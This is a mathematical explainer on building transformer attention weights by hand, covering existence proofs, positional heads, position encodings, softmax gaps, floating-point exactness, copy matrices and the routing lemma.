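# Hand-built attention weights that route tokens by position, and what they prove about transformers

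## Attention heads and what an existence proof claims

A transformer is a neural network that represents each token in a sequence (a word or piece of a word) as a vector of numbers and updates those vectors layer by layer. Large language models are transformers. Training on data normally sets a transformer's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. But one can also show that a transformer can compute a given function by choosing the weights by hand and proving that the resulting network gives the right answers. The hand-chosen weights are called a construction, and the proof that they work is an existence proof.

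Many constructions work by moving tokens according to their position in the sequence. The method has three parts (select, copy and cancel), all of which happen in the attention layer.

### One attention layer in matrices

Each position $i$ holds a vector $x_i$ with $d$ coordinates. The number $d$ is the width of the network. The vector is the residual stream at that position, and every layer adds its output to it instead of replacing it. An attention layer contains one or more heads, and each head has four matrices: a query matrix $W_Q$, a key matrix $W_K$, a value matrix $W_V$ and an output matrix $W_O$. For a receiving position $i$ and a source position $j$ the head first computes a score,

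$$q_i = W_Q x_i,\qquad k_j = W_K x_j,\qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}},$$

where $d_{\text{key}}$ is the number of coordinates in a query. The softmax function then turns each row of scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}.$$

The table $A$ is the head's attention map. The head averages the value vectors $W_V x_j$ with these weights, multiplies the result by its output matrix, and the layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the residual stream:

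$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j,\qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + \sum_h W_O^{h}\, r_i^{h}.$$

Textbooks often write the last step differently, stacking the vectors $r_i^h$ of all heads into one long vector and multiplying it by one large output matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that the two forms are the same, because cutting the large matrix into one block per head turns the product into the sum above. Heads in one layer therefore run independently, and their outputs add.

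*I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* describes a model with one head and width 8 that continues the string aabaabaab… on inputs of up to five letters. Five coordinates mark the position, two mark the letter, and the last one is free. For the input aab, the query at the third position has the entry 1024 in the coordinates for positions two and three. Each key is the position marker, so the scores are $1024/\sqrt{8} \approx 362$ for positions two and three and 0 for position one. Softmax gives the last two letters a weight of one half each and the first letter less than $10^{-157}$. The value matrix writes $+1$ for a and $-1$ for b into the free coordinate, so the head's output there is $\tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(-1) = 0$, apart from the first letter's tiny contribution. After aa it would be 1. The remaining weights turn 1 into the prediction b and 0 into the prediction a.

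### Where a head attends and what it moves

Write the vectors $x_i$ as the rows of a matrix $X$. The whole head then fits in two formulas, with softmax applied row by row:

$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X\, W_Q^\top W_K\, X^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}\right),\qquad \operatorname{head}(X) = A\,X\,(W_O W_V)^\top .$$

The attention map $A$ multiplies $X$ from the left and mixes positions. The value-output matrix $W_O W_V$ multiplies from the right and acts on each vector separately. The four matrices enter only through the two products $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_O W_V$, which *Emergence of the transformer architecture as the score of entropic laws* (2026) describes as playing independent roles. The first product determines where the head attends and the second determines what it moves from there, so someone writing weights by hand can choose them separately. In the aab example, a different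 value matrix would make the same head carry position markers instead of letters, without changing the map.

The weights are chosen independently of $X$, but the attention map $A$ still depends on $X$. In a content-based head, $A$ changes when the tokens change. In a positional head, it depends only on the tokens' positions, so for sequences of a fixed length $A$ is constant and the head is a linear function of the token vectors. This makes positional heads much easier to analyze by hand. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) constructs such heads by setting the content part of the score to zero, leaving only a term for relative position.

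The desired attention map also doesn't determine the weights, so a construction is one of many that would work. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) notes that, in its own construction, many query and key matrices give the same attention map and the heads can be reordered freely.

### The rest of the network

The first residual vector, $x_i = e(t_i) + p(i)$, is the sum of an embedding of the token $t_i$ and an encoding of its position. The simplest choice is to make both one-hot, with a 1 in the coordinate reserved for that token or position and 0 everywhere else. Without the position encoding, an attention layer with no mask would treat the input as unordered.

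Language models also apply a causal mask, which sets the score $s_{ij}$ to $-\infty$ whenever $j > i$. Later positions then get weight zero, so the network cannot copy the token it has to predict.

After each attention layer comes a feed-forward layer, which works on every position separately:

$$\operatorname{FF}(x) = W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 .$$

The feed-forward layer supplies the logic that attention lacks, but it moves no information between positions. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) gives explicit matrices that let the layer compute the larger of two numbers, or any Boolean function of a few bits, without error.

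Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. It steadies training but complicates proofs, because it changes every coordinate at once. Many constructions leave it out. Others store each number with its negative. Yang and colleagues explain that this makes the mean zero, so the normalisation can only rescale the vector. Finally, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into one number per possible token, and another softmax turns those numbers into probabilities.

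### The claim and its quantifiers

Let $T_\theta$ be the network with weights $\theta$, $D$ the set of allowed inputs and $f$ the target function. An existence proof establishes

$$\exists\,\theta\ \ \forall x \in D:\quad T_\theta(x) = f(x).$$

The same set of weights has to work for every input. If the weights could change with the input, the claim would be trivial, because for any single input we could use a network that always outputs the right answer to that input. For the task of repeating a string, *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) requires that the same parameters, run and read out in the same way, reproduce every source string up to the length limit.

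The set $D$ matters as much as the weights, as the handmade aab network shows. *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* reasonably excludes the letter pair bb from the domain, because the target sequence never contains it. But one-letter inputs must be excluded too. At the first position the head has only one letter to attend to, so its output after a is 1, the same as after aa. Since the final readout ignores position, the network makes the same prediction in both cases, but the sequence has a after the first letter and b after the second. The claim that this network continues aabaab… is therefore true for inputs of two to five letters but not for one-letter inputs.

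When $D$ is finite, weights of some kind always exist, because a feed-forward network with one hidden layer of $K$ units can reproduce any list of $K$ distinct inputs and their outputs. An existence proof for finite $D$ is therefore informative almost entirely because of its bound on the network's size. Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, use this fact about feed-forward networks as a lemma, but they are clear that it cannot be the theorem. Their grammars have fixed depth and generate finitely many sentences, but memorising them all would take a number of neurons that grows exponentially. They prove that $d$ transformer blocks followed by $5d+7$ feed-forward layers suffice for a grammar of depth $d$, with stated bounds on heads and neurons.

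### Exact and approximate constructions

An approximate existence proof has one more quantifier in front:

$$\forall \varepsilon > 0\ \ \exists\,\theta\ \ \forall x \in D:\quad \lVert T_\theta(x) - f(x)\rVert \le \varepsilon .$$

The weights may now change with $\varepsilon$. Nandakumar and colleagues prove a statement of this form, measuring the error as the total probability that the model gives to words that cannot come next. This error is positive for any finite weights whenever some word is forbidden, because the final softmax gives every word a positive probability. Softmax inside the attention layer similarly gives some weight to positions that should get none, and many constructions are exact only under hard attention, an idealised version that puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position or positions. The resulting error matters little when the targets are 0 or 1. Yang and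 colleagues, for example, keep the error of a lookup below one quarter and use a feed-forward layer to round the result.

Proofs usually assume real numbers, but computers round. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, dealt with this problem for small networks that a language model had written from a plain description of the task. None is a transformer, but transformers have the same problem. They proved that if the absolute values of the terms entering each unit sum to at most $2^{24}$ times that layer's smallest step, then 32-bit arithmetic makes no rounding error in any order of summation. Running the network on every input in the domain then proves whether it is correct there. They certified 12 of 15 networks on their stated domains. The certificates also show where a network stops working. One that finds shortest paths is exact up to a distance of 4,096 and wrong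 beyond it. Written weights prove nothing until someone checks them. Another network, which names the weekday of a date, contained the constant 4 where it needed 5 and was off by one day on every date until they corrected it.

### One length or all lengths

Two quite different claims hide behind "a transformer can do this on sequences":

$$\forall N\ \exists\,\theta_N\ \forall x,\ |x| \le N:\ T_{\theta_N}(x) = f(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists\,\theta\ \forall x:\ T_\theta(x) = f(x).$$

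In the first kind, each maximum length $N$ may have its own network, possibly a larger one. In the second, a single set of weights handles every length. Theorists call this the question of uniformity. Yang and colleagues accept both kinds of construction but want papers to state how the network depends on length and how much computation that dependence requires. Without some limit on the dependence, the claim can become absurd, because the weights for each length could store the answers to an undecidable problem for inputs of that length. The attention maps of Nandakumar and colleagues are tables with a row and a column for each position up to a maximum, so their result is of the first kind.

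Yang and colleagues adapt from earlier work a two-layer transformer with fixed weights for checking whether brackets are balanced. At each position, it computes the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, divided by the position. It also averages a record of any place where that balance went negative. The string is balanced exactly when both numbers are zero at the end. The same weights compute these numbers for every length, but to turn them into a yes or no, the network must distinguish 0 from a balance as small as $1/n$ and a violation record as small as $1/n^2$, for a string of $n$ brackets. A feed-forward layer with fixed weights has a fixed tolerance, so it can't do this for every $n$. The construction therefore covers all lengths if someone outside the network inspects the last vector, but only lengths up to a chosen maximum if the network produces the answer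 itself.

The same gap appears whenever a theorem concerns information inside the residual stream. Saying that a linear map can read off the target means that some vector $u$ satisfies $u^\top x_i = f(x)$, while saying that the model outputs the target means that the network's own final layers compute it. The second claim is stronger and can require many more layers. In the grammar construction of Nandakumar and colleagues, the transformer blocks leave the grammatical symbols in their own coordinates, where a linear map can separate them. The other $5d+7$ layers convert those symbols into the permitted next words.

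### Why people write weights by hand

The practice is older than the transformer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trace exact constructions for recurrent networks to Siegelmann and Sontag in 1995. In 2021, Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, a programming language whose programs describe what a transformer's attention and feed-forward layers can do. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, which compiles such programs into transformer weights.

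People construct weights by hand for different reasons. Theorists want to know which functions the architecture can compute. Tracr's makers wanted networks with known mechanisms to test methods that try to recover mechanisms from weights. A construction can also serve as a hypothesis about trained networks. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) compared products of its handmade matrices with products of trained ones, since many different factors give the same product. An existence proof doesn't show whether training finds a given construction. Some people want the computation itself. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists projects that build a processor, and in one case a file system, into the weights of Qwen language models. The maker of the aab network spent an evening on it to understand attention.

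By 2025 the useful tricks were spread across many papers, each with its own notation and assumptions about the architecture. Yang and colleagues collected them in the *Cookbook* as recipes with the matrices written out. They mark which feed-forward recipes are exact and list the kinds of attention that each attention recipe works with.

Language models have since begun writing network weights directly. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra can write a working network for the video game Breakout in a single reply, without tools. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights are non-zero, and two models translated the network back into Python code that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states tested. On handwritten digits, for which nobody has a short rule, Astra's networks averaged about 50% accuracy, compared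 with 82% for matching each image to the average picture of each digit.

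## Making a head attend to a chosen position

To copy a token from one position to another, a construction first needs a head that scores the source position highest, whatever tokens the sequence contains. Only the query matrix, key matrix, mask and position encoding affect which position scores highest.

### Positional and symbolic heads

Take a receiving position $n$, and let $a_{kj}$ be the score that the $k$-th earlier token would get if it stood at position $j$. In the original sequence only the diagonal entries $a_{jj}$ occur. The others arise when we rearrange it. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, use such rearrangements to define two kinds of behaviour. A head acts positionally on an input if permuting the earlier tokens leaves the score at every position unchanged. It acts symbolically if every token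 keeps its score wherever it moves:

$$\text{positional:}\quad a_{kj}=a_{jj}\ \text{ for all } j,k;\qquad\qquad \text{symbolic:}\quad a_{jk}=a_{jj}\ \text{ for all } j,k.$$

Here is one table of each kind for three earlier tokens (rows) and three positions (columns), the positional one on the left:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&5\\0&0&5\\0&0&5\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\5&5&5\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

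The first head attends to position three, and the second attends to the second token wherever it is moved. "Symbolic" is stricter than "content-based". A head that favours a certain token, but more strongly when it is nearby, is content-based but not symbolic.

The definition holds the receiving token fixed, so a head can act positionally and still use that token to choose which position to attend to. For instance, the token may be the number of the position to look up. The head's attention map is the same for all inputs only if its query doesn't depend on the receiving token either.

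Urrutia and colleagues treat position and the token's vector as separate inputs to the attention score. When a network instead adds $p(j)$ to the token embedding, the test must permute the tokens but leave the encodings in place. Otherwise the encodings would move with the tokens, and the test would classify a head that depends only on $p(j)$ as symbolic.

If a head acts both ways on the same input, then $a_{jj}=a_{kj}=a_{kk}$ for every pair of positions. All the scores are equal and the head attends uniformly to the earlier tokens. Urrutia and colleagues extend this to heads that come close to both. Let $D_{\text{pos}}$ be the mean squared change in score when a random earlier token replaces the one at a random position, and $D_{\text{sym}}$ the mean squared change when a random token moves to a random position. Their exclusion theorem is

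$$\operatorname{Var}(a_{jj})\ \le\ D_{\text{pos}}+D_{\text{sym}}.$$

The proof is short. Draw $j$ and $k$ independently at random. The variance is half the mean squared difference between $a_{jj}$ and $a_{kk}$, and one can go from the first to the second by way of $a_{kj}$:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(a_{jj}-a_{kj})+(a_{kj}-a_{kk})\big]^2\ \le\ \mathbb E(a_{jj}-a_{kj})^2+\mathbb E(a_{kj}-a_{kk})^2 .$$

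The first term on the right is $D_{\text{pos}}$ and the second is $D_{\text{sym}}$.

The theorem forces a flat attention map only when $D_{\text{pos}}$ and $D_{\text{sym}}$ are both small compared with $1/n$, so the usual summary, "close to both means almost uniform", is safe only for short inputs. The theorem bounds an average over positions, and it leaves out the receiving position's own score. Suppose a head gives one of 1,000 earlier positions a score of 10 and the others 0, whatever the tokens. Then $D_{\text{pos}}=0$ and $D_{\text{sym}}\approx 0.2$, which looks close to both, but softmax puts about 96% of the weight on that one position.

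Hand-written weights have to make the attention scores depend on position. Urrutia and colleagues also prove that a head acting symbolically cannot return the token at a position given by the last token, because swapping earlier tokens leaves its output unchanged.

### Hard attention and ties

Yang and colleagues distinguish three versions of hard attention, which differ only when several positions share the highest score. Leftmost hard attention puts all the weight on the first of the tied positions, rightmost hard attention puts it all on the last, and average-hard attention divides it equally among them. For the scores $(1,3,3,0)$, the attention weights are $(0,1,0,0)$, $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$, respectively.

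If we multiply all the scores by a growing factor, softmax approaches average-hard attention. When there is a tie, it never approaches leftmost or rightmost attention, so a construction that uses either one needs something extra to work in an ordinary transformer.

When the highest score is unique, all three versions agree, and the important quantity for softmax is the gap between the two highest scores. In the formulas below, the query matrix includes a factor of $\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$, which cancels the division in the score.

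### Writing the map in directly

Some architectures add a number $b_{ij}$ to each attention score that depends only on the two positions. If $W_Q=0$ and $b_{ij}=\ln A_{ij}$, softmax undoes the logarithm, and the head's attention matrix is exactly $A$. This works for any $A$ with positive entries and rows that sum to 1, and it uses no coordinates of the residual stream.

Real architectures restrict the table. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) describes the version in the language model T5, where $b$ depends on the distance $i-j$ through 32 learned numbers. Each distance from 0 to 15 has its own number, so a head can single out any of them. Distances 16, 17 and 18 share one number, and all distances from 128 upwards share the last. Another scheme, ALiBi, lowers each score by the distance times a fixed slope.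 If the queries are zero, the highest score is always at the current token, and even with a slope of $\tfrac12$ that token gets only about 39% of the weight in a long sequence.

### One-hot positions

A one-hot position encoding gives the freedom of a full table with ordinary matrices. Let $M$ be the part of $W_Q^\top W_K$ that acts on the position coordinates. Then

$$s_{ij}=e_i^\top M e_j=M_{ij},$$

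so the score table is the matrix itself. To attend to the previous token, let $W_K$ read out $e_j$ and let $W_Q$ turn $e_i$ into $e_{i-1}$. The score is 1 at $j=i-1$ and 0 elsewhere, which is a gap of 1. The first position has no predecessor, and under a causal mask it attends to itself. The cost is a width of at least $N$ for sequences of up to $N$ tokens.

*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* uses this method for a head that reads a whole group $I$ of offsets, such as the last four tokens. With the query on the left, its matrix is

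$$M=\lambda\sum_{p}\sum_{o\in I}e_p\,e_{p-o}^\top .$$

For five positions and the offsets 1 and 2, this is

$$M=\lambda\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0&0\\0&1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every position in the group has score $\lambda$ and every other position has score 0. If the group has $m$ members among $n$ visible positions, each member gets weight $e^\lambda/(m e^\lambda+n-m)$, which tends to $1/m$ as $\lambda$ grows.

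The task in the paper is more general. It asks for weights $\alpha_o$ that sum to 1 over the group but may be unequal, and no value of $\lambda$ can produce those, because equal scores always give equal weights. The repair is to add a logarithm to each score:

$$M=\sum_{p}\sum_{o\in I}(\lambda+\ln\alpha_o)\,e_p\,e_{p-o}^\top,\qquad A_{p,\,p-o}=\frac{\alpha_o e^{\lambda}}{e^{\lambda}+n-m}.$$

The members of the group now have the right proportions for every $\lambda$, and raising $\lambda$ only reduces the attention on other positions. For example, suppose offsets 1, 2 and 3 have target weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with 100 visible positions and $\lambda=10$. The original matrix gives each offset 0.333. The corrected one gives them 0.498, 0.299 and 0.199, and the other 97 positions share the remaining 0.004. An offset with target weight zero stays out of the group. The paper's default experiments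 use equal weights within each group, for which the original matrix is correct.

### Position codes with fewer coordinates

A width of $N$ takes a lot of compute and memory for long sequences. The position vectors need not be exactly orthogonal, as long as the correct position scores highest. Suppose they satisfy $p_j\cdot p_j\ge 1-\varepsilon$ and $|p_i\cdot p_j|\le\varepsilon$ for $i\neq j$. A query equal to $p_q$ then scores at least $1-\varepsilon$ at position $q$ and at most $\varepsilon$ elsewhere, a gap of at least $1-2\varepsilon$.

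Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, note that the number of such vectors grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. The width therefore needs to grow only as $\log N$. Yang and colleagues build the vectors by drawing every coordinate at random from $\pm1/\sqrt m$, with

$$m=\left\lceil \frac{12k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln(2N)\right\rceil,$$

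which fails with probability at most $N^{-k}$. For $\varepsilon=\tfrac14$, $k=1$ and $N=1{,}000$ this guarantee asks for 1,460 coordinates, more than one-hot vectors use, so it saves width only for longer sequences.

One-hot position vectors are linearly independent, so a query matrix can send each one to its predecessor. When $N$ position vectors have fewer than $N$ dimensions, generally no matrix can do this for all of them. Yang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each position already stores its target's vector next to its own, which doubles the width. Edelman and colleagues don't need the shift, because in their constructions one extra position with a constant vector reads the whole sequence.

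A quadratic score manages with three position coordinates: 1, $j$ and $j^2$. The query for target $q$ is $(q,1)$ and the key is $(2j,-j^2)$, so

$$s_{ij}=2qj-j^2=q^2-(q-j)^2 .$$

The score is highest at $j=q$, and the two neighbours score exactly 1 less. To attend to the previous token, the head uses $q=i-1$, which $W_Q$ can compute from the coordinates $i$ and 1. At position 5, the scores for positions 1 to 5 are then 7, 12, 15, 16 and 15. The drawback is that the encoding contains numbers as large as $N^2$.

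Sometimes a network cannot obtain $q$ itself. Counting by uniform attention, for example, yields $q/i$ and $1/i$, with a denominator that changes from position to position. The layer-norm hash removes the denominator by normalising the vector $(q,1,-q,-1)$:

$$\operatorname{lh}(q)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{q^2+1}}\;(q,\,1,\,-q,\,-1),\qquad \operatorname{lh}(q)\cdot\operatorname{lh}(j)=\frac{4(qj+1)}{\sqrt{(q^2+1)(j^2+1)}} .$$

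Layer normalisation removes the overall size of a vector whose mean is zero, so the hash of $(q/i,\,1/i,\,-q/i,\,-1/i)$ does not depend on $i$. The score is four times the cosine of the angle between $(q,1)$ and $(j,1)$, and reaches its maximum of 4 only at $j=q$. For large $q$, these two directions are almost parallel when $j$ is next to $q$, so the score there is only about $2/q^4$ below the maximum.

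The hash also needs a change to the architecture. Standard layer normalisation acts on the whole residual stream, so anything else stored there would alter the scale. Yang and colleagues insert a matrix before the normalisation to zero out everything except the four coordinates.

### The previous token from an alternating code

Under rightmost hard attention, a position code that alternates between $-1$ and $+1$ is enough if the only target is the previous token. Yang and colleagues use two heads with a causal mask. In the first head, every query is 1 and the key at position $j$ is $(-1)^j$, so all even positions tie for the highest score and the head attends to the last one it can see. At position 5, for example, positions 2 and 4 tie and the head picks 4. The second head has the opposite keys, so it picks the last odd position. The first head therefore finds the previous token at odd positions,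 and the second finds it at even positions. In each case, the other head returns the current token.

A feed-forward layer then uses $(-1)^i$ to keep the right output, if the copied values lie in a known range. The first position has no predecessor, so it should output 0. Yang and colleagues detect this position by averaging $-(-1)^j$ over all visible positions $j$. The average is 1 at the first position and at most $\tfrac13$ everywhere else.

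This construction fails under softmax because of the ties. At position 5, the first head gives positions 2 and 4 about 0.42 each, and larger scores only push both weights towards one half. Adding a small term that increases with position, such as $j/N$, breaks the ties. The term is at most 1 while the even and odd scores differ by 2, so a position of the wrong parity still cannot get the highest score. However, the gap between the predecessor and the next candidate is only $2/N$.

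A strict causal mask, which hides the current position as well as later ones, makes the task easier. A single head with the score $j/N$ then selects the predecessor, because $i-1$ is the last unmasked position. The first position has nothing to attend to, so it needs a separate rule.

### Rotary encodings

Many current language models don't add a position vector to the embedding. Instead, rotary encodings rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, two coordinates at a time. If $R^{\varphi}$ is the rotation of the plane by the angle $\varphi$, one pair of coordinates contributes

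$$s_{ij}=q_i^\top R^{(j-i)\theta}\,k_j .$$

To attend to the token $o$ places back, give every token the same key $v$, a vector of length 1, and every position the same query $R^{-o\theta}v$. Then

$$s_{ij}=\cos\big(\theta\,(j-i+o)\big),$$

which is highest at $j=i-o$. With one-hot token embeddings, a key matrix whose columns all equal $v$ gives every token the same key.

Urrutia and colleagues apply this idea to the task of looking up the position given by the last token. They make the query depend on that token and set $\theta=\pi/n$ for inputs of length $n$. Angles above $2\pi/n$ can fail because the cosine repeats, so a second position may score as high as the target.

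Their proof assumes that the position with the highest weight determines the output. This is true when the tokens are all different, but the weights of repeated tokens add up. For the tokens abbb, with the first position as the target and $\theta=\pi/4$, a has weight $e^{1}\approx 2.72$ before normalisation and the three b's total 3.52, so the network outputs b. Multiplying the query by a large enough constant fixes this.

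The same geometry works with an encoding added to the embedding. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (Hampe, Strobl and colleagues, 2025) uses evenly spaced points on a circle, $(\cos\tfrac{2\pi j}{m},\sin\tfrac{2\pi j}{m})$, to represent the integers below $m$ as dictionary keys. The points for two equal integers have dot product 1 and those for two different integers at most $1-1/m^2$, so $O(\log m)$ bits of precision are enough to distinguish them. When the points represent positions, $W_Q$ only has to rotate them by a fixed angle to select a fixed offset, so the shift that is difficult with nearly orthogonal vectors is easy with these points.

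More frequencies widen the gap. Summing $\cos(2\pi f(j-q)/m)$ over $f=1,\dots,m$ gives $m$ at the target and 0 at every other position. This is the same pattern as one-hot vectors produce, but the width is again proportional to $m$.

### Position from the causal mask alone

A transformer with a causal mask can attend by position without a position encoding, but only after its first attention layer. In the first layer, a head's score depends only on the two tokens being compared, so the head acts symbolically on every input. Kazemnejad and colleagues use this layer to compute each token's position and later layers to act on it. In their construction, every sequence begins with a start token. The embedding has one coordinate that is 1 for all tokens, one that is 1 only for the start token, and an empty one for the result.

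The first head gives all tokens the same key, so at position $t$ each of the $t$ visible positions gets the weight $1/t$. The value matrix reads the start-token coordinate, and the head writes

$$\frac1t\,(1+0+\dots+0)=\frac1t$$

into the empty coordinate. A feed-forward layer turns $1/t$ into $t$. In the next layer, the query $(1,-t)$ and the key $(j,1)$ give the score $j-t$, which falls by 1 for every step back. On its own this score favours the current token. To select another position, the feed-forward layer can also write $t^2$, and the quadratic score does the rest.

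Kazemnejad and colleagues justify the conversion from $1/t$ to $t$ by noting that a feed-forward network with enough hidden units can compute any function. This works up to a maximum length $N$, because a piecewise-linear function through $N$ points needs only about $N$ units. It doesn't work for all lengths with one set of weights. The input $1/t$ always lies between 0 and 1, where a fixed feed-forward layer has bounded output, but $t$ grows without limit.

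### How far softmax is from hard attention

Suppose position $j^*$ has the highest of $n$ scores and every other score is at least $g$ lower. The softmax denominator is at least $e^{s_{j^*}}$, so every other position gets a weight of at most

$$A_j\le e^{s_j-s_{j^*}}\le e^{-g}.$$

Together the $n-1$ wrong positions get at most $(n-1)e^{-g}$. Hard attention would give that weight to $j^*$. Each unit of misplaced weight counts twice in the total difference between the two rows, once where it is missing and once where it has gone:

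$$\sum_j\big|A_j-A_j^{\text{hard}}\big|=2(1-A_{j^*})\le 2(n-1)e^{-g}\le 2n\,e^{-g}.$$

Yang and colleagues take this bound from Edelman and colleagues and use it to choose the scale of the scores. For their error limit of one quarter on a copied bit, setting $2Ne^{-g}=\tfrac14$ gives

$$g=\ln(8N).$$

For 1,000 positions, the required gap is $\ln 8000\approx 8.99$. The true error is smaller than the bound because a copied bit is wrong only by the misplaced weight, which is at most $999/8999\approx0.11$. The required gap grows slowly with sequence length, reaching about 15.9 for a million positions.

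If a construction has the gap $\gamma$ before scaling, multiplying its query matrix by $\ln(8N)/\gamma$ is enough. The factors for 1,000 positions differ enormously:

| Construction | Width for $N$ positions | Smallest gap at $N=1{,}000$ | Factor on the queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot positions | proportional to $N$ | 1 | 9 |
| Nearly orthogonal vectors, $\varepsilon=\tfrac14$ | proportional to $\log N$ | 0.5 | 18 |
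| Quadratic score | constant | 1 | 9 |
| Alternating code with $j/N$ added | constant | 0.002 | 4,500 |
| Rotation by $\pi/N$ | constant | $4.9\times10^{-6}$ | 1.8 million |
| Layer-norm hash | constant | $2\times10^{-12}$ | $4.5\times10^{12}$ |

If the width is constant and the coordinates are bounded, the codes must get closer together as the number of positions grows, and the gap shrinks. The quadratic score avoids this by using unbounded coordinates.

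The quadratic score also does better than the general bound suggests, because that bound treats every wrong position as if it were a closest rival. In fact a position at distance $r$ from the target scores $r^2$ lower. With a factor of $c$ on the queries, the misplaced weight is at most

$$2\sum_{r\ge1}e^{-c r^2},$$

which does not depend on the length of the sequence. For $c=3$ it is just under 0.1. This is why a quadratic lookup needs no maximum length, as Yang and colleagues point out. Bounded scores can't achieve this. If all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, the target's weight is at most $e^{2B}/(e^{2B}+n-1)$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows.

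### When rounding makes the selection exact

In real-number arithmetic, a single softmax head always gives some weight to positions other than the chosen one, although additional heads can subtract this weight exactly, even with finite scores. On a computer, a small enough weight rounds to zero. Yang and colleagues point out that once this happens to $e^{-g}$, softmax equals average-hard attention exactly.

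Programs usually subtract the highest score from every score in the row before taking exponentials, so the target contributes $e^0=1$ and every other position at most $e^{-g}$. The smallest positive 32-bit number is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$, and anything below half of that rounds to zero, so the other positions contribute nothing when the gap exceeds about 104. In 16-bit half precision, a gap of about 17.4 is enough. The handmade aab network has a gap of 362, so it selects its two letters exactly in 32-bit arithmetic.

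The scores must also remain accurate after rounding. With up to 4,096 positions, 32-bit arithmetic represents every term of the quadratic score exactly. Multiplying the scores by 128 raises the gap to 128 and adds no rounding error, because 128 is a power of two. The head then puts a weight of exactly 1 on its target and exactly 0 on every other position.

The layer-norm hash does much worse. Its highest score is 4, and 32-bit numbers just below 4 are about $2.4\times10^{-7}$ apart. Somewhere past position 50, the gap between the target's score and its neighbour's is smaller than that spacing, so the two scores can round to the same number, and scaling them afterwards cannot separate them.

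## Value matrices that copy tokens

When a head puts all its attention weight on one source position $j$, it adds $W_OW_V\,x_j$ to the residual stream at the receiving position $i$. The value-output matrix $W_OW_V$ determines which part of $x_j$ the head copies and which coordinates it writes that part to.

### Copy matrices

Divide the stream into three blocks: token coordinates $t$, position coordinates $p$, and a free block $f$ that starts at zero. Tokens and positions are one-hot. (Embeddings in which the two overlap need extra assumptions.)

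The identity matrix is a poor choice for copying tokens because it also copies the position vectors, which later heads need to tell positions apart. On the input "dog bites man", a head that attends to the previous token with $W_OW_V=I$ leaves the third position with $e_{\text{man}}+e_{\text{bites}}$ in its token block and $e_3+e_2$ in its position block. The second position likewise has $e_2+e_1$ in its position block. A head in the next layer that looks for position 2 then gives positions 2 and 3 the same score, because both contain $e_2$.

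The cure is to put zeros in the columns that read position. In the matrices below, the columns show which block the head reads and the rows show which block it writes to:

$$\text{plain copy: }\begin{pmatrix}I&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad \text{copy into fresh coordinates: }\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\I&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The plain copy leaves the positions intact but adds "bites" to "man" in the token block, and the sum doesn't show which is the current word. The other matrix writes the copied token into the empty third block, changing the stream at position $i$ from $(t_i,\,p_i,\,0)$ to $(t_i,\,p_i,\,t_j)$, so both words can be read separately.

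To apply a linear map $A$ on the way, replace $I$ by $A$. The two factors are then

$$W_V=\begin{pmatrix}A&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_O=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\I\end{pmatrix}.$$

*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* uses value matrices of the form $[A\ \ 0]$, with a different $A$ for each head. It needs no output matrix because the heads' outputs go straight into the scores for the next token. With one-hot tokens, each column of $A$ is the vector the head writes when it attends to the corresponding word. If the vocabulary is dog, bites, man in that order, then $A=(1\ \ 0\ \ 1)$ writes 1 for a noun and 0 for a verb. This takes one free coordinate instead of the three needed to copy the whole token, which helps if later layers use only the part of speech.

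### The routing lemma

Constructions rarely spell out such matrices in full. They rely on a fact that Yang and colleagues call the routing lemma: a linear map applied just before or just after a layer can be absorbed into the layer's weights. Let $R$ act on every vector before an attention layer and $L$ on every vector after it. Since $L$ passes through a weighted sum,

$$L\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,(Rx_j)=\sum_j A_{ij}\,(LW_O)(W_VR)\,x_j .$$

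The attention weights stay the same if $W_QR$ and $W_KR$ replace $W_Q$ and $W_K$. For a feed-forward layer the new weights are $W_1R$, $LW_2$ and $Lb_2$, with $b_1$ unchanged. (The published proof has $LW_1$ where it should have $LW_2$, a misprint.)

The lemma lets an author reorder, duplicate or delete coordinates without further justification. If a copying head reads tokens from coordinates 1 to 3 but an earlier layer wrote them to coordinates 7 to 9, a permutation $R$ fixes the mismatch without adding a layer.

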